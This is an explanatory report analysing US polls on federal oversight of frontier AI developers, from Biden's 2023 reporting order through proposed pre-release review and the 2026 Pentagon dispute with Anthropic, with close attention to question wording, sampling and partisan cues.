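# US public opinion on government oversight and control of frontier AI companies

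## Did Americans support Biden's AI executive order and its reporting rules?

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked Americans how much the federal government should control frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models. Under a reporting requirement, a developer must tell the government about large training runs and safety test results. Pre-release review is stricter, since officials check a model before it becomes widely available to the public. Some proposals would also let the government give a company orders in an emergency.

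Support for regulation was high from the start, though few people had given the subject much thought. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, drew on some 28 surveys from that year alone. It found high support across them, but fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue.

President Joe Biden made the mildest of these controls federal policy on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2, in the text that the Federal Register (2023) published, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies working on "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, automate the discovery of software flaws for cyberattacks, or evade human control. Developers had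 to keep the government informed about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 gave officials information but did not let them block a model's release.

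Biden drew his legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and collect information from it. (The Trump administration threatened in 2026 to use the same law against Anthropic.) The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" (MPR News, 2025).

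### The AI Policy Institute and its first surveys

Much of the early polling on the order, and on rules like it, came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson co-founded and that went public in August 2023. AIPI openly wanted regulation. In its launch statement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it promised to advocate "a cautious approach", to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and to use what it learned to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It later described its work as "independent research and polling" in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

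AIPI's polls can still be sound even though it is an advocate, and YouGov, a commercial pollster, did the interviewing for the first ones. The first survey, of 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023, found 56% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% against and 30% unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Monmouth asked a similar question by telephone in January 2023, about an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Both results appear in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls. Support was almost identical, and the difference in opposition probably comes in large part from how easily respondents could say that they did not know. AIPI's lopsided ratios of support to opposition therefore deserve less weight than its support figures.

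In the July poll, 82% of respondents agreed that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 13% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them, so a question offering two opposed statements might have produced a lower figure. The distrust still seems real, because 73% agreed when the AI Policy Institute repeated the item in a later poll, *AIPI Survey*.

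The AI Policy Institute also asked about specific controls, some of them far stronger than reporting. In its July survey, 64% supported licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for developers of advanced models, and 65% wanted developers to demonstrate safety before release. In September, 64% of 1,118 voters wanted the government to create an organisation to audit AI and 14% did not (*Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*). In December, voters backed giving the government the capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research by 64% to 16% (*Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*).

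Support was nearly the same for an audit body and an emergency shutdown power, although the two are very different. Most likely, respondents were expressing a general wish for somebody to supervise AI and gave little weight to the details of each proposal. The result for Biden's order fits this pattern.

### The poll on the order

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,132 registered voters through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, and weighted the answers to match the expected 2024 electorate. According to its announcement, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support…*, 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it, which leaves 16% with no stated view. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. AIPI left the Democratic figure out of its announcement. If Democrats made up between a third and two-fifths of the weighted sample, the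 overall 69% implies that 76% to 78% of them supported the order, about 13 percentage points more than Republicans.

In the result closest to the reporting requirement, 71% thought that testing and monitoring of large, powerful training runs was important and should become stronger. Only 10% thought such requirements unduly restricted AI companies. Judging by AIPI's summary, the question had no obvious answer for respondents who thought the existing rules were adequate. AIPI also listed provisions that "prevent companies from training powerful AI models without Americans' knowledge" among the most popular, but gave no percentage. That description is generous, because Biden's order required companies to inform the federal government, and the public would have learned only what officials chose to pass on.

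The announcement omits the question and the field dates, so it is unclear whether respondents saw Biden's name or a summary of the order, and how favourable any summary was. AI Impacts dates the poll to October 2023. If that is right and AIPI waited for the signing, the interviews took place on the last two days of the month, when most respondents could have known little about the order beyond what was in the question.

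Relying on a press release is a weakness here because AIPI's releases contain small errors. The launch statement gives 72% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up, but AI Impacts lists 72% to 12% on one question and 82% to 8% on another. Errors of that size would not overturn a 69% to 15% majority.

A week later Ipsos (2023), a pollster with no stake in the matter, asked 1,120 adults about the order's contents. The survey, conducted on 7–8 November, listed ten "proposed policy initiatives around AI" without mentioning Biden or an order. Respondents supported standards, tools and tests to make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy by 76% to 12%, and half of the sample supported them strongly. Standards for detecting AI-generated content had 73% support. More federal money for AI research had the least support, with 48% in favor and 36% opposed.

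Ipsos' write-up of its poll, *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, reports that more than 70% of both parties supported four of the ten items, including the safety standards. The headline overstates the result, because the poll covered ideas from the order and not the order itself. None of the ten items covered the reporting requirement. Ipsos had asked a more relevant question in April 2023, when 77% supported and 12% opposed making companies disclose information such as data sources and training processes. That question, which AI Impacts reproduces, did not specify who would receive the information.

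Despite approval of such rules, few Americans thought the White House was the best institution to make them. Over the weekend before Biden signed the order, Morning Consult and Axios asked 2,203 adults to choose the best entity to regulate AI. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a collection of polls compiled by the communications firm Seven Letter, shows that 5% chose the White House, 12% Congress and 26% a new government department for AI. The largest group, 34%, thought that nobody could regulate it effectively.

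### How precise these figures are

AIPI and Ipsos both used opt-in respondents, who sign up to take online surveys and whose answers the pollster then weights to resemble the population. A probability sample is instead drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. According to AP-NORC's *October 2023 Methodology* (2023), NORC at the University of Chicago selects households for its panel with "a known, non-zero probability" and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person, reaching a pool that covers about 97% of US households.

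Just before the order, on 19–23 October, AP-NORC (2023) interviewed a probability sample of 1,017 adults about AI in elections, with a margin of error of ±4.1 points. *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* reports that 66% favoured a federal ban on false or misleading AI images in political ads. This is some evidence, from a better sample, that Americans accept federal rules on AI, but it has no bearing on developers' duty to report.

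The margin of error measures how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people, with opinion evenly split and the usual 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With n = 1,132, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 points, but AIPI reports 3.8. The gap most likely comes from weighting. If a sample has too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each one more heavily, and the result then depends on fewer people. A margin of 3.8 points corresponds to n = (0.98 / 0.038)², or about 665, so AIPI's 1,132 interviews were about as precise as 665 randomly drawn ones.

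This loss of effective sample size is ordinary for an online poll. YouGov (2024) interviewed 1,145 people that March and also reported a margin of error of ±3.8 points, "adjusted for weighting". The spread of its weights implies an effective sample of about 660.

A margin of error cannot correct for how people who join survey panels differ from people who don't. Ipsos takes the strict view that margins of error are "not applicable to online non-probability polls". It instead publishes a substitute based on a statistical model, which was ±5.1 points for its November survey after allowing for weighting. Chance cannot explain a lead of 69% to 15%, but the party figures are much less precise. If Republicans were a third of AIPI's sample, the margin of error on their 64% would be nearly seven points.

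### The Republican appetite for repeal in 2024

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began telling campaign audiences he would cancel it. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as Fortune reported. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that repeal would be "good for Americans and innovators".

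AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people that month about repealing the order. *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a Politico newsletter (Robertson, 2024), reported that 43% of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than Democrats (so about 23% of Democrats).

Republican opinion may have shifted much less than this result suggests. In 2023, 64% of Republicans supported the order, so up to 36% opposed it or had no view, and the smallest shift that fits both polls is 7 points. A shift that small could be sampling error, which is close to 10 points for a comparison between the two polls if each had about 200 effective Republican respondents. The true shift was probably larger, since some of that 36% must have been unsure in 2023, but neither AIPI's announcement nor Robertson gives the shares of Republicans who were opposed or unsure. The 20-point gap between the parties in the July poll is more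 certain because it is about twice its margin of error.

The contrast may have arisen because Republicans followed their party's leaders, because the two questions measured different things, or because Republicans cooled on AI regulation over the intervening nine months. Other polls from the period help narrow down these explanations. *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk* (Robertson, 2024) covered an AIPI survey on a plan from Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader. TIME reported another AIPI poll, from late June, on whether to race ahead with AI.

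| When | Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | More federal funding for AI research | 60% | 43% | Ipsos |
| Jan 2024 | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 75% | Seven Letter |
| Early June 2024 | Federal funding for safety tests (Senate plan) | nearly 75% | 38% | Robertson |
| Early June 2024 | Monitoring to keep dangerous AI from adversaries (Senate plan) | 84% | 72% | Robertson |
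| Late June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach over maximum speed | 75% | 75% | TIME |
| July 2024 | The strictest of three policies for a second Trump term | 30% of Biden voters | 31% of Trump voters | Robertson |
| July 2024 | Repeal of Biden's order | about 23% | 43% | Robertson |

A general decline in support for regulation is the weakest of the three explanations. Three-quarters of Republicans wanted more regulation in January 2024, and the same share preferred caution to speed in late June. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that even in the week Trump revoked the order, 74% of each party chose mandatory safety measures over no regulation.

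The July poll is the best evidence for a party cue. The same respondents who split by 20 points over Biden's order hardly differed on how strict policy should be under Trump. Only 3% of Trump voters wanted to remove all regulations, compared with 5% of Biden voters. The timing also fits a party cue. In January 2024, voters were still unsure which of the two likely nominees to trust on AI, Colson observed in the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll: Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI Over Those Who Take Hands-Off Approach*. By July, Trump's position was in the party platform. In May 2026, when Trump was expected to sign his own AI safety order, 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*.

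Yet Ipsos found a 17-point partisan gap on research funding in a question that named nobody. On Schumer's plan, Republicans were cool towards paying for safety tests but warm towards monitoring, although the same Democrat sponsored both. What a proposal involves and whether it costs money matter, as well as who is behind it. Biden's order was long, and a Republican could want it revoked for its provisions on discrimination or immigration while approving of safety tests.

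The explanation therefore depends heavily on the wording of the 2023 question. If AIPI named Biden then and 64% of Republicans still approved, his name alone did not put most of them off, and Trump's campaign against the order becomes a likely explanation. If AIPI described the order's contents without his name, the change of question could explain most of the contrast. Even the exact 2023 wording would not settle the matter, because Trump made his pledge between the two polls, and one question was about support while the other was about repeal. To separate the explanations, a pollster would have to show a random half of respondents the order under Biden's name and the other half the same rules without it, which none of these polls did.

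## How much further than reporting do Americans want oversight to go?

From 2025, pollsters asked more often about rules stricter than Biden's reporting requirement, and most Americans favoured those too. The size of the majority depended a good deal on the alternative respondents were offered.

In the week that Trump revoked Biden's order, AIPI surveyed 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose safety mandates, 7% chose no regulation and 20% were unsure. The mandates went far beyond reporting, as they would have required developers to adopt safety and security measures and, before releasing an advanced model, to have a government board certify that they had accounted for extreme risks.

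The question did not offer a middle option, in which companies follow safety rules but need no board's approval, so respondents who wanted that had to choose between the board and no regulation. The 73% is therefore strong evidence that few Americans want developers to go unregulated, but weaker evidence that the public wants a board to license each model. Support was lower for a more concrete proposal in the same AI Policy Institute survey, which asked whether Congress should give the existing US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. On that question, 56% were in favor, 12% were opposed and 32% were unsure.

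### Standards, a temporary ban or no regulation

AIPI returned to the subject on 10–11 June 2026 with a survey of 1,007 likely voters. As in 2025, it offered three policies two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

- Under safety standards, developers would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. AIPI had dropped the certification board.
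- Under a ban, building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe.
- Under no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no new rules.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards over no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Standards over a ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
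| A ban over no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

In pairwise votes, majorities preferred standards to a temporary ban, and preferred each of these to no regulation, all by wide margins. The results form a consistent ranking, which pairwise votes do not always produce.

The totals also give a rough idea of what people who wanted standards would choose if they could not have them. This assumes that nobody ranked standards last, since they are the middle option in strictness. The 21% who chose a ban over standards would then have liked a ban best, and the 8% who chose no regulation over standards would have liked no regulation best. In the choice between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose a ban and 17% chose no regulation. Subtracting the first two groups leaves 42 percentage points for a ban and 9 for no regulation, so everyone else, mostly people who liked standards best, preferred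 a ban by more than four to one.

Support for all three winning options rose between the surveys, mainly because fewer people were unsure. AIPI limited the later survey to likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely. Among respondents who chose an option, 91% preferred standards to no regulation in both surveys, and 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026 preferred standards to a ban. The share preferring a ban to no regulation rose from 73% to 79%, barely more than sampling error. Dropping the certification board made no visible difference, so respondents had probably given it little weight.

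### How much the wording matters

AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways in June 2026, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Oversight option | For | Against | Opposing case in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
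| A focus on safety review over a focus on opportunity | 69% | 19% | Fast innovation, staying ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required over voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, official control over products |
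| Government-led over company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence over companies, slower AI development |

In its own report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute treats these as different framings of one idea, but some are different policies. The bill that drew 71% support would have companies run the tests, while the proposal that drew 59% would have government experts run them. Both questions included almost the same opposing argument, so part of the 12-point difference may reflect who does the testing.

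AIPI also writes that its forced choices "paired" each option "against its strongest objection". Six of the eight questions do include an opposing case, usually a fair one. In the question on formal review, for instance, opponents warn that it could "create red tape, slow innovation, and give government officials too much control". But the question behind the 78%, AIPI's most prominent result, is the least balanced and contains no objection to standards. It offers protection against bioweapons on one side and no benefit on the other, where an opponent of regulation would have mentioned cheaper products, faster medical research or competition with China. Support averaged 66% across the six questions with an opposing case, which is a better summary of the survey.

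Hearing arguments from both sides modestly reduced support for mandatory cybersecurity standards in the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey. The first question mentioned only the standards' purpose, protection from theft by foreign adversaries, and 68% supported them while 9% were opposed. When the institute asked again with both sides' arguments, including the objection that such rules are burdensome and deter innovation, support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. The shift might have been larger if different people had answered each version, since some respondents probably stuck to their first answer.

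Changing the alternative has a much bigger effect. In June 2026, 57% of voters preferred a ban on new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the same ban and 47% chose the alternative. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs, so it is unclear from the poll which of these changed people's preferences. Opposition was higher still when no alternative was offered. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72% of adults in a September poll by Quinnipiac University would oppose a data centre in their community.

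Polls on halting advanced AI show the same pattern, with many people willing to accept a pause but preferring rules. In the summer of 2025, 67% of adults favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a pause, reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% backed both. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. These majorities are compatible with AIPI's finding that only 21% would choose a temporary ban over mandatory standards.

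The highest figures in AIPI's June survey came from statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" drew 86% agreement and 6% disagreement. Eighty-four percent agreed with a statement that combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it.

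Agreement with such statements is high partly because agreeing takes less effort than weighing two policies, and some people agree out of politeness or haste. The statement also gives a reason to agree and none to disagree. Respondents did not have to consider who would control the switch, what would happen to hospitals or businesses that relied on the system, or whether a guarantee is possible. The AI Policy Institute notes that its question specified no mechanism and that researchers regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

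*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, shows how readily people accept a plausible argument. Respondents received a briefing and read arguments for and against each proposal before making a decision. The survey found that 83% were convinced by the argument that the government should prevent harm from AI and not just react to it, but 60% were also convinced that it should "only intervene when there is clear evidence that a problem has occurred". At least 43% must have found both arguments convincing, although they conflict.

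Americans' support for human control of AI also appears outside the agree/disagree format, so the format alone doesn't explain it. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults how important various goals should be to the government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. That question didn't mention a cost either, so it shows support for the goal but not what people would give up for it.

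### Required or voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, eight days before AIPI's survey began, Trump issued an executive order asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* describes the order as a modest increase in oversight that kept his broader deregulatory stance.

AIPI asked voters to choose between voluntary and required review, and they preferred required review by 65% to 22%. The question described each system in a sentence and included no arguments for either, so it is the clearest evidence that most voters wanted more oversight than the order offered. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, only half of whom chose required review.

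Support had looked even stronger a month before the order. In the YouGov poll behind the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, 82% backed White House vetting and 4% opposed it. But officials had not yet decided whether vetting would be compulsory. Mitchell reported at the time that it might apply to every frontier model, only to companies seeking government contracts, or only to companies that volunteered. The 82% could therefore include many people who would have been content with a voluntary scheme. The institute, which commissioned the poll, wants the government to test AI for its effects on children and families, and it urged the administration to "think even bigger".

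In late September, Trump announced that the industry would police itself. Claims Journal reported that company leaders agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, and that the government added no new federal rules. The Quinnipiac poll, which finished two days before the announcement, found that 74% of adults did not trust AI company leaders.

### What other pollsters found

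AIPI wants regulation and used an opt-in panel, so its results need checking against surveys with other sponsors and better samples. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tests whether people still support regulation after hearing arguments from both sides. Experts from both sides reviewed the briefings and arguments, according to its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After hearing five arguments for and five against, 79% of 1,202 adults favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 20% opposed it. In 2024, 81% of 3,610 registered voters had favoured it. Both samples also came from opt-in panels.

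The test applied to programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. It would have looked for bias, legal violations and weak data protection, but not for help with bioweapons or loss of human control. Of the Maryland surveys, the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closest to covering frontier models. It found that 77% favoured an international agency with authority to inspect large-scale AI projects.

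Maryland's 79% is higher than most of AIPI's figures partly because its respondents had no "not sure" option. Without AIPI's unsure respondents, support for oversight ranges from 72% to 85% across the six AIPI questions that included an opposing case, which is similar to Maryland's result.

Surveys using probability samples found similar results in 2025 and 2026, though their questions were vaguer. Gallup surveyed its randomly recruited panel in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. This question was fairer than AIPI's choice between standards and no regulation because it stated the tradeoff, and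 the sponsor had no obvious interest in the result. However, Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

Fox News interviewed 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, in May 2026. Of these, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, 19% put innovation first, and 77% thought federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Few people would oppose protecting the public interest, so we can infer little from the 80% about support for specific controls. A December 2025 Fox poll offered a stronger alternative, rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten voters still favoured a careful approach (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

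YouGov also runs a regular survey on AI, with an opt-in panel and no outside sponsor. In the wave of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 48% of 1,099 adult citizens wanted much more regulation, 27% wanted somewhat more, 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less.

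Support falls only slowly as controls become stronger. In July 2026, 89% of adults backed mandatory disclosure of safety test results, and 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, while 80% backed federal authority to block a risky system, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In Maryland's 2025 survey, however, more people backed a test that could keep a program off the market (79%) than a requirement that companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI (74%).

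Americans tend to prefer independent experts to the government or companies for checking AI systems. In Gallup's survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Navigator Research likewise found that independent experts were the most trusted to regulate AI. AIPI did not offer independent experts as an option, and its respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A law requiring developers to pass an outside body's tests would probably be more popular than one that gave the testing to a federal agency, but none of these polls compared the two directly.

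## Do Americans support forcing AI companies to comply, or taking a share of them?

Nearly all the controls in the earlier polls would have made developers more cautious. In February 2026, however, the Trump administration demanded that Anthropic drop limits on what the US military could do with its AI model, Claude. Pollsters soon asked Americans whether the government should be able to force a company to comply. That summer they also asked whether the public should own part of the industry.

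### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 and won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or in weapons that select their final targets without a human decision. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow full access, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026).

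Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain or to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting requirement, to make the company put government orders first. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told DW that using the Act to control an AI company in this way would be "unprecedented".

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

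Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the government on the other law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

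### Polls on compelling a company

Four pollsters covered the dispute in its first weeks. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the deadline, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF published the firm's memo in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters on 6–8 March for a group that campaigns against government surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March. The marketing agency TEAM LEWIS surveyed 1,000 people in March and published the results on its website (Robbins, 2026).

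In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share who sided with the government, and the second is the share who sided with the company.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% to 45% | 28% to 57% | 54% to 29% | ITIF |
| Compel unrestricted access for military operations | 39% to 53% | 27% to 67% | 55% to 36% | Data for Progress |
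| Compel unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data | 29% to 66% | 23% to 74% | 40% to 52% | Data for Progress |
| Side with Hegseth or with Anthropic | 31% to 47% | 4% to 78% | 62% to 14% | Change Research |
| Approve of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 48% to 24% | not given | not given | Robbins |

More people opposed compulsion than supported it each time, but the 10-point margin on emergency laws is not firm. At the time, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. A fifth were unsure about the emergency laws, and ITIF acknowledges in its memo that the numbers could shift as awareness grows. ITIF also paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether the survey named the Defense Production Act or explained what it allows.

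The evidence from Data for Progress is better. Its questions first gave the government's reason for wanting access and then the companies' objection. Respondents had to agree or disagree that the government "should be able to compel" access. That format tends to inflate agreement, which should have helped the government, but most people still disagreed. However, the questions asked about "unrestricted access", which is about the least attractive form of the demand. In the Morning Consult survey, 46% thought the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant, so a question about access under a judge's supervision might have found more support.

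A majority of Republicans would compel an AI company to serve military operations, but only a minority would compel it to help analyse Americans' location, browsing and phone records. The same people answered both questions, so at least 15% of Republicans must have accepted compulsion for the first purpose but not the second. In 2023, AIPI's respondents hardly distinguished between an audit body and an emergency shutdown power. People seem to distinguish more between government powers when the question includes the purpose.

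The sponsor's press release, Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), is less careful than the poll. It reports that 52% of Republicans opposed forced access to analyse personal data but omits that 55% supported it for military operations. Its title also refers to the Trump administration's plans, although neither AI question mentioned Trump or asked about a plan.

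Party differences were largest when the question named a politician. Change Research described the dispute as one between Anthropic and Hegseth, and Democrats were 64 points more likely than Republicans to side with the company. On the question about emergency laws, Democrats were 28 points more likely to be opposed. Hegseth's name probably accounts for much of the difference, though Change Research also polled voters two weeks later, after news of the designation and the lawsuits. The firm wrongly describes support for Anthropic as holding "across party lines". In its own poll, Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one, while independents favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%.

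A more general question from the same poll, which left out both names, asked what should happen if a company objects to certain military uses of its software. Of those polled, 42% thought the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% thought the military should be able to use the technology regardless. Some of the 31% who supported Hegseth may therefore have liked him or the administration more than the principle. The compromise option would also have attracted some of his less committed supporters.

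Few people who sided with Anthropic can have done so because they trusted AI companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. Anthropic's two limits were themselves popular. In ITIF's results, 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before lethal force is used, including 81% of each party, and 54% considered AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, compared with 30% who considered it necessary. A company that refused a popular request might get much less sympathy.

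### Why the designation polled well

The TEAM LEWIS survey appears to contradict the others, with twice as many people approving of the supply-chain designation as disapproving. Morning Consult had asked a similar question and found nearly the reverse, as 47% regarded penalising Anthropic as government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. (Those figures seem to cover all adults. Among people who had heard of the dispute, the split was 50% to 35%.)

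The wording probably explains most of this. "Penalizing" a company implies that it has displeased the government, and "overreach that sets a dangerous precedent" gives respondents a reason to object. A "supply-chain risk" sounds like a finding by security experts. Respondents who had never heard of the dispute could easily assume that officials had found a flaw in Anthropic's software, and approve of them acting on it.

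The designation also differs from compulsion: it stops the Pentagon and its contractors from buying a product, whereas the Defense Production Act would have forced the company to supply one. A person can consistently support the military's right to choose its suppliers and oppose forcing companies to supply it. Even the California court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to pick another AI vendor.

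Some respondents may have approved because they were wary of military AI. Robbins reports that 38% thought restricting the Defense Department's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness, while 14% thought it would weaken readiness. In Morning Consult's survey, three-quarters of adults thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Someone with that view could see removing Claude from the Pentagon as a safety measure, even though Hegseth had complained that Anthropic was too restrictive.

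These explanations remain conjecture, because Robbins does not give the full questions or explain how the agency drew and weighted its sample. Another of the agency's results does fit the other polls, with 61% wanting private companies to have a major or limited say in decisions about military AI and only 24% wanting the government to decide alone. The survey is therefore poor evidence that Americans wanted to force Anthropic to comply.

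### Compelling disclosure and compelling service

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government, and 69% of voters supported his order. Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make a developer supply its model for purposes the developer had ruled out, and only 35% of adults supported using emergency laws to force compliance. The public may well judge the two uses differently because reporting helps officials guard against dangerous products, while forced supply stops developers from limiting how officials use their models.

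None of these polls compared the two uses of the Act, and the gap between 69% and 35% could also reflect differences in the pollsters, the questions and the president. Compulsory disclosure of safety tests was still very popular under Trump in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), so the change of president can't explain the whole gap. In that survey, though, the information would have gone to the public and not just to officials.

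Whether people sided with the government or the companies also depended on the subject. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. On military use, Change Research's respondents had been much more likely to favour the company than the military. Even with Anthropic, more people trusted the government (30%) than the company (14%) to judge whether one of its models was safe, though the other 56% said they did not know enough about the case to have an opinion.

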